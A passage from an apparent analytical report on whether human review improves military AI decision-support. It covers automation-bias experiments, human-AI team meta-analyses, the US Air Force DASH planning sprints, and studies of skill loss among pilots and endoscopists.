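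Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to strike a better balance. Their results fit this pattern. The predicted rate of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

People's skill at the task also affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Keeping one's own answer more often makes sense only for people who are better at the task than the AI.

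Changing an answer is not always a sign of automation bias, however, because the advice is sometimes right. Horowitz and Kahn assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so about half of it was wrong, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Another of their results comes closer to measuring how well people evaluate advice. Among people who had done badly during practice, they looked at the changes that either corrected or introduced an error. The share that corrected an error rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

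The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, on a question with two possible answers. Most participants were close to guessing, and the advice they received was also close to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom people listen to when they are unsure than about whether a competent operator would catch a machine's mistake.

### Cadets at West Point

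Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias as how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. Cadets did this in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Algorithm aversion, the study's term for failing to follow correct advice, was almost identical in the two groups, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

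These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. The 3.9% for cadets is 20 of the 516 easier rounds in which they received AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. Kahn and colleagues' regression uses only the 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the advice was wrong, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and beliefs about it. The predicted rate of following wrong advice is then 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). Both rates are roughly double the raw percentages, and the cadets' rate is still about half the civilians'.

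Even these rates probably understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because some people's first answer was already wrong. The advice agreed with them, so they had no right answer to abandon.

The aversion figures have a similar but more serious problem. If about half of the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 of the easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion, which would mean that cadets failed to follow correct advice almost 90% of the time. But most cadets could identify most aircraft without help, so in many of these rounds the advice must have agreed with the answer they had already given, and they had nothing to switch to. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for keeping an answer, such as confidence in that answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common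 than bias is therefore much weaker than it looks, and the 45% is not a rate of false overrides.

The reason the cadets followed wrong advice less often is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the regression neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected them.

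Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need less advice. The regression is evidence against this explanation, because the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, which had no significant effect of their own. But five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have missed part of the difference.

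The groups also differed in other ways. The civilian survey included people from nine countries and took place in 2022, three years before the cadets'. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. Women made up 57% of the civilians and 28% of the cadets, but sex had no significant effect in the regression.

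For oversight of a more capable machine, the study's most important limitation is that its measure of automation bias leaves out the harder rounds. In those rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues excluded these rounds because nobody could have known whether the advice was right, which is reasonable if the aim is to count avoidable mistakes. But an officer who cannot recompute a strike plan is in much the same position as a cadet in a hard round. The study shows that cadets often resist advice they can see is wrong, but it provides much less evidence about how they respond to advice they cannot check.

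The machine was also no more accurate than a coin toss. The cadets' reluctance to switch looks like good judgement partly because the advice was so poor. With a 95% accurate adviser, the same reluctance would probably have made them miss many correct answers.

The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. Paying attention to test results is a good habit in the field, where they should indicate something about a machine's accuracy. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to accuracy, so the habit could not help the cadets tell good advice from bad.

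### Following answers that people could have checked

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found far more deference among people using a chatbot. They call it "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish this from giving a tool a limited task while continuing to think, as when someone uses a calculator.

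Shaw and Nave's three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. Shaw and Nave had given it hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

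In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

These results include both rates in the override condition. People who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. At those rates, a reviewer improves on a machine only if the machine is less than about 73% accurate. With a 95% accurate machine, she would lower the pair's accuracy to about 89%. This estimate is generous to her because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. The rates might also be different with a better machine, since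 people who found it reliable would probably reject fewer of its answers, right or wrong.

Participants had little idea that the chatbot was misleading them. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer.

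The second experiment added time pressure. An accurate chatbot made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, but a faulty one still lowered their scores. Gupta (2026) reports in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, a student newspaper column, that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a faulty answer rather than reject it. The figure is second-hand, but one would expect an increase because checking an answer takes longer than accepting it.

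In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether it was right. They conclude that this may have partly reduced cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it, and the machine's faulty answers still lowered accuracy. Officers have a strong incentive to get targeting right, but they seldom get immediate feedback. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it can't show how much payment alone would have achieved.

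*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) separates these a little. Its experiments let people decline to answer, and making AI advice available nearly eliminated refusals. When correct answers earned money, participants asked for advice less often and were more accurate. They also became somewhat more willing to say that they didn't know, but still much less willing than people without access to AI. An officer who cannot judge a plan may do best to admit it and ask for more time or another opinion. These experiments suggest that a ready answer on the screen makes her less likely to consider this, even when she has good reason to be careful.

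The proportion of wrong advice that people followed ranges from 8% to 80% across these studies:

| Participants | Machine's accuracy | People's accuracy without it | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulator (Skitka) | 88% | 84% | 65% |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | about 50% | 77% (in practice) | 8.3% |
| Young civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | about 50% | 52% (in practice) | 18.2% |
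| Chatbot users (Shaw and Nave) | about 50% | 46% | 80% |

The rates differ partly because the studies counted different people. Shaw and Nave's 80% covers only people who had chosen to ask the chatbot, who were therefore probably less sure of the answer. The West Point rates cover everyone who received wrong advice, whether or not they wanted it, except people who had already made the same mistake on their own.

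Whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's advice probably matters as well. Participants in the aircraft task had to answer first, so following advice that contradicted them meant admitting a mistake. Skitka's students and Shaw and Nave's chatbot users could act on the machine's answer without forming their own. Most decision-support systems also allow this, because forming an answer first would use up the time they are meant to save. The low rates at West Point may therefore be partly due to the requirement to answer first, which a targeting cell would be tempted to drop.

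The machine was not much better than the people using it in any of these studies. The largest gap was in Skitka's study, where the aid outperformed students working alone by about four percentage points. In the other studies, participants could have matched or nearly matched the machine by ignoring it. The experiments are good evidence that people miss mistakes they are able to detect. They provide only indirect evidence about mistakes people can't detect, though those are unlikely to be easier to catch.

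### What officers say and what they do

In attitude surveys, soldiers look fairly cautious about AI. Before interpreting their experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets' and civilians' general views of AI. They scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits (87.7 against 72.5) but also more likely to call it dangerous (36.2 against 16.2). Cadets leaned slightly against the view that AI is more accurate than humans on balance (−6.9), while civilians leaned clearly towards it (26.6).

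Paul Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can work out how much each feature affects stated trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise this study and an earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory, but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

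This is encouraging as a description of what officers believe they should do, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with a recommendation on the screen and a minute to decide. The students in Skitka's study also thought their aid was less reliable than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Stated trust predicted reliance in both Horowitz and Kahn's survey and Shaw and Nave's experiments, but it did not predict which participants in the West Point study would follow wrong advice.

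Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, watched what trainee officers did instead of asking them. The 81 participants, from the Australian Defence Force Academy, played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and either clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger had a gun in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips also showed boxes and labels like those from object-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

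Trainees were about as likely to make the right decision with correct labels, incorrect labels or none at all, and the differences were not statistically significant. Dobos and colleagues point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume that soldiers will pay attention to it, but these trainees seem to have relied on what they could see for themselves.

There are several possible reasons. Some trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong. Skitka's students followed their aid despite a similar warning, but they were busy with a joystick and would have had to look elsewhere to check it. The trainees had only one thing to watch, and the label was beside the object it described. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people tend to trust what they see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar technology,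 especially when the stakes are high. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Ignoring the labels mattered because, in one series of clips, trainees often made bad decisions without them. In these clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the higher-resolution clips trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistaken shots, but they made no measurable difference.

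## Trials comparing people, machines and the two together

To find out whether a machine would do better without people, a trial has to score people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine on the same task. The rate at which people follow wrong advice doesn't settle this. The team's score can be compared with that of people alone to see whether the machine helps them, and with the machine's to see whether they help it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call a gain over people alone "human augmentation". They call a gain over whichever of the two scored higher alone, which is a stricter test, "human-AI synergy".

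One experiment in their review shows how much the choice of comparison matters. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone got 73%, and the two together got 69%. The team was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone. In every 100 reviews, people must have wrongly overruled the AI four more times than they rightly overruled it. The same researchers repeated the set-up with pictures of birds to classify and an equally accurate AI. People were better at this task, getting 81% right alone, and the team got 90%.

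The officer with the strike plan is like the people reading hotel reviews, in that her machine planner performs better than she does. A trial that left out the planner's score when working alone would therefore make her contribution look more useful than it was.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues found 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describing 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, machines alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes from these experiments using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or how much individual scores typically vary. A *g* of 0.5 means that the team's average score was half a standard deviation higher.

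| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
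| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with a machine's help than without it, but the better partner alone would usually have outperformed the team. The team's performance depended on which partner was better, which matters a great deal for oversight. Teams outperformed both partners when the people were the better judges, but fell about half a standard deviation short of the machine when the machine was better. On average, those teams still beat people working alone by 0.74 standard deviations.

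Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, an officer who plans much worse than the software will probably also be poor at spotting its bad plans. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments did not measure skill at the task separately from skill at judging the machine.

Another possible reason is that in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The results therefore can't show how much of the loss in performance came from consulting a weaker judge and how much came from putting that judge in charge. Software that weighs both opinions, like that of Steyvers and colleagues, can gain from a weaker partner. A targeting program might likewise benefit from an officer's report of a friendly patrol without giving her a veto. The meta-analysis includes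 too few such systems to show whether this would work.

Strike planning involves both types of task, since writing a plan is creation and approving one is a decision. The small gain for creation tasks could have been due to chance, and only about 10% of the effect sizes came from such tasks, so relying on that gain would be unwise.

Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Assigning parts of the task to each partner in advance looked more promising, with an average *g* of 0.22, but that average came from only three experiments and was far from significant.

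These averages are a poor guide to how a given targeting cell would perform. The experiments used crowdworkers, students and doctors on very different tasks, and their results varied much more than chance would explain. Most also measured average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including, even if they lower the average, when they prevent "rare but very undesirable errors". The meta-analysis doesn't show whether people are good at catching those errors.

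### Whether newer AI changes the result

Some evidence suggested that the losses were fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The machines, the tasks or the ways of combining people and machines might have improved.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the losses again in a larger analysis of experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. They drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier set. Teams beat people alone by an average effect size of 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner working alone. Without the experiments with the most outlying results, the shortfall was 0.20 and still statistically significant.

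Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from comparisons that included the AI's score when working alone. The other 91% can show only whether people did better with AI than without it. An armed force that relied on this literature to justify human review would find many positive results, but most of them don't measure whether a human reviewer improves on the AI's own performance.

AI agents did nearly all the work of finding, reading and coding the papers, so the result calls for some caution. The researchers and an AI from a different model family checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. This second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and the disagreements came from papers whose full text it couldn't open. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues note that different models may still make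 similar mistakes. The new result is more credible because it matches one that people produced by hand from different studies.

Measured against the better partner working alone, teams in the larger analysis also did better when people and AI divided the work. This fits the earlier hint, and military teaming concepts recommend this arrangement. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers treat the finding as a reason to run controlled experiments.

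### Little chance to learn

People in the earlier experiments may have done badly partly because they had little chance to learn to tell when the machine was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers. In the typical study, people had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and nobody told them the right answers. Only ten studies gave feedback on outcomes in any condition.

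In studies with feedback, human-machine teams had an average *g* of 0.12 relative to the better partner alone, compared with −0.17 in studies without it. Neither figure differed clearly from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The gap was wider when the machine also explained its answers, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps people find explanations persuasive whether or not they are sound, and need to see outcomes before they can tell which to believe.

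None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that gave feedback may explain their better results. The gain with explanations is estimated from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues found that the effects kept the same direction after adjusting for other features of the studies, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

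In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned from feedback to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Aligning with the AI improves the score, but a person can do it by objecting less often, without getting better at recognising the machine's mistakes.

Armed forces can give officers this kind of practice on problems with known answers, such as recorded radar tracks. It works less well for plans, because a plan's results are a poor guide to its quality. Berger and colleagues caution that late or noisy feedback hinders learning.

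### The Air Force sprints

The US Air Force has run trials on work much closer to the officer's. In a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, companies and military programmers spend about two weeks building AI tools for one part of battle management, and operators try them in a simulated conflict. In the first sprint, in 2025, staff made decisions seven times faster with the tools, according to Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

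DASH 2, in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a known target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was "on par with human performance".

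Officials gave different figures elsewhere. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain in speed at sixteenfold. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the programme, said the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make the software about 120 times faster. He also said the software produced ten plans and the operators three, a roughly threefold increase rather than a thirtyfold one. The two officials may have meant different tools or different parts of the process, but the published accounts don't explain the discrepancy.

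Generating more options at the same error rate also produces more bad ones. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 300 options would include about 90 bad ones. Nobody could review 6,000 options in an hour, because that would allow only 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked its options, so a battle manager would mostly look at the top few. The error rate among those top options matters more than the overall rate, but the accounts don't include that figure.

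Ohlund added that changing a single algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations must have had a common cause. Claude's example of a bad proposal, an infrared-guided weapon for use in cloudy weather, may result from a fault of this type. A battle manager can catch such a fault repeatedly with little effort if she knows about it, but otherwise she may miss it every time, however carefully she reads.

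### Machine plans at 97%, human plans at 48%

In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to full courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes.

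This competence gap is far larger than the one in the laboratory studies of automation bias, where the machine was little better than the people using it. But it probably overstates the difference between a good tool and a good staff, because the 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes typical human performance. Henley gives no score for the average tool or the best human team, and doesn't say how many plans the evaluators judged.

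Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and people often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

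Some of these handicaps would also exist in a real war. Staffs get tired, forget figures and face problems nobody trained them for, so a comparison with rested specialists would have its own bias. The data preparation is a more serious concern, because a company can't tidy up information that arrives during a battle. The simulation also left out most of the weather. Organisers added its effects by hand, as events such as airfield closures, so the software may have had fewer chances to repeat the kind of mistake Claude described.

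Even if the scores are right, they compare the machine alone with people alone, so they don't show whether an operator reviewing the best tool's plans would raise or lower the 97% score. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist with the Air Force Research Laboratory, predicted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams would "outperform any person or machine working independently". The published figures don't test that claim of synergy. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams tended to do worse than the machine alone when the machine was the better partner.

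Planning offers reviewers one advantage over labelling radar tracks, because an officer who rejects a plan can ask for another. Suppose 97% of a tool's plans are valid and she rejects half of the invalid ones. If the replacements come from a staff whose plans are valid 48% of the time, she can reject only about 1.4% of the valid plans before she does more harm than good. She also loses 19 minutes with each rejection. If the software writes the replacements instead, and they are as likely to be valid as its other plans, her rejections help as long as she rejects invalid plans at a higher rate than valid ones, which is a much easier standard to meet.

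This calculation assumes that the second plan doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. DASH 2 gives reason to doubt that, since so many of one tool's errors had a common cause. If the software has the wrong range for a missile, asking it for another plan will probably produce the same error. A plan from a different company's tool might be safer, provided it doesn't use the same faulty data.

### Whether operators could tell good plans from bad

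The evidence on how well people judged the tools' output is anecdotal. Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, so people noticed some errors. The accounts don't record how many errors they missed or how many sound proposals they rejected.

Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, another participant, said he would normally think of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed a sensor. The exercise made him consider satellites, which might do the job without putting an aircrew in danger, but he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He is therefore probably least able to check the software's most useful suggestions, which are the ones he wouldn't have thought of himself.

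Operators in DASH 3 trusted the software more as they used it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Whether growing trust is appropriate or dangerous depends on how good the tool is. Operators used several tools of differing quality, so the Air Force could have checked whether they trusted the better ones more, but Henley doesn't report such a check.

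A sprint could directly measure how well operators evaluate plans. Organisers would mix plans containing known faults with sound ones, have operators review them under normal time pressure, and count how many of each kind the operators rejected. They would then compare the plans operators approved with the software's first choices on the same problems. Some of the faults should involve other services' weapons, since operators seem weakest there.

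### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for several functions in one exercise. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended actions for dealing with a target, another matched weapons and other capabilities to those actions, and a third built full courses of action from the matches. The tools could come from different companies. If each were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91% of the time, and the operator approving the final plan might not see where it had gone wrong.

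All the companies' tools appeared in the same interface. This makes them easier to use, but it may also make it harder for operators to learn which company's tool to trust, unless the screen shows whose tool is running.

Operators acted as "expert evaluators" who were told to stress-test the software's logic and report its limitations to developers sitting behind them. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks with the software in the time one task had taken a week earlier. He called its options accurate, but the account contains no accuracy figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was "ongoing" and that early trends showed faster decisions and potentially more viable options.

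Another DASH followed in July, with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. This time the laboratory had software that assessed runs in real time, both with and without the companies' tools. Frost said that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. The article gives no figures for the accuracy of the tools, the operators or the two together.

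Ohlund said that the July experiment focused on game theory and that the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems in which operators must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to what commanders face in war, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on which plans were good, and therefore on whether an operator was right to overrule the software.

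## Studies of skill loss among people who rely on machines

The operators in the Air Force sprints had learned their work without the software. Officers who join a staff that already uses it may write few plans of their own, and their experienced colleagues will write fewer each year. If this makes them worse at judging the software's plans, the override condition will get harder to meet the longer the system is in service, even if the software never changes.

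### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem for operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Operators who take over from a machine need skills that they no longer use. Physical skills get worse without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at manual control. Operators remember what to do more easily if they have had to recall it often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing the results, which a classroom course can't replace. Because they take over when something has already gone wrong, their skills have declined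 by the time they need more skill than usual. If the plant then behaves oddly, they may not know whether the fault is in the plant or in their own correction.

An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm also knows too little about what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an alarm doesn't leave time for that.

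Even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. He can't follow its calculations in real time, so he can only check whether its decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designers considered inadequate for making them.

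She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Her paper is mainly an argument and doesn't measure anyone's skills over time. It also assumes that the person who finds a fault may have to do the job himself. But the officer with the strike plan can reject it and ask the software for another, so she may only need to recognise a bad plan. The question is whether she can still do that after she has stopped writing plans.

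### Three ways to lose a skill

A planner with ten years' experience may lose skill once software writes the plans, though refresher training can probably restore much of it. A lieutenant who arrives after the software may never acquire the skill, in which case refresher training would have nothing to restore. He would also have no earlier test score to show that anything is missing.

An officer can also become worse at evaluating a machine's plans without becoming worse at planning. Suppose she still writes good plans in exercises and has learned from experience that the software doesn't account for cloud cover. If an update fixes that fault but introduces a new one in the refuelling calculations, she becomes worse at judging this machine, even though she plans as well as before.

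How well an operator must be able to do a job in order to check a machine's work depends on the type of mistake. She has to find a target herself to notice that the software left it out, but to notice that an infrared-guided weapon won't work through cloud, she only needs to know about that limitation and remember to check for it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's view that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for. That seems right for omissions, but a checklist might be enough for some known faults.

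### One error every five weeks

An officer who reviews 20 recommendations a week from a machine that errs once in 100 will encounter an error every five weeks on average, or about ten a year. Because the errors won't arrive evenly, more than a third of five-week periods will contain none. If she catches half of the errors, she will recognise about five a year.

An operator may never learn about some of the machine's errors, because a strike can fail for many reasons. If she rejects a good plan, nobody flies it, so she doesn't find out that it would have worked. If she reviews 1,000 plans a year and gets reliable word on only one error in ten, she would learn of about one error a year from a machine that errs once in 100 plans, and one a decade from a machine that errs once in 1,000.

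A commander would struggle to notice that an officer had become worse at catching the machine's errors. If the machine makes ten errors a year and her catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, she would catch an average of three a year instead of five. But an officer who still catches half would catch three or fewer in about one year in six by chance. Unless someone plants errors for her to find, routine work contains too few to give her much practice or to show her commander whether her skill has declined.

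### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying time, 73% of it in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots could generally still fly by hand using only the basic instruments, although just two said they practised this even sometimes. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer, and only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their charts. Almost all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what had to happen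 next.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they did on Air France Flight 447, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times before they resolved the problem, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments in training did no better.

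The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often failed to work out what it was or respond correctly. An officer who finds a route odd may be in the same position, because she still has to find out whether it is an error.

The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so it can't establish that automation made them worse. Casner and colleagues compare their results with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. Hand-eye skills held up well, but cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, deteriorated significantly. Those pilots had stopped flying, whereas airline pilots still supervise the automation, which might help maintain their skills. The similar pattern in the two studies makes skill loss a plausible explanation for the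 2014 results. The pattern is also discouraging for planning staffs, whose work is nearly all cognitive.

Staying mentally engaged may help people keep their skills. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), but this may be because better pilots concentrate better. Casner and colleagues also question whether people can learn to pay closer attention to a system that seldom fails.

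### Endoscopists

Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

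Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months or so afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study is observational, so nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in the study's second period. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

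Another of the study's figures is a reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about eight percentage points. Either this tool helped much less than usual, or something lowered detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could have done so if doctors also looked less carefully when the AI was on, but so could a change in the patients.

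Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
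|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but this doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23%. The inexperienced doctors were about a year and a half further into their careers by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase.

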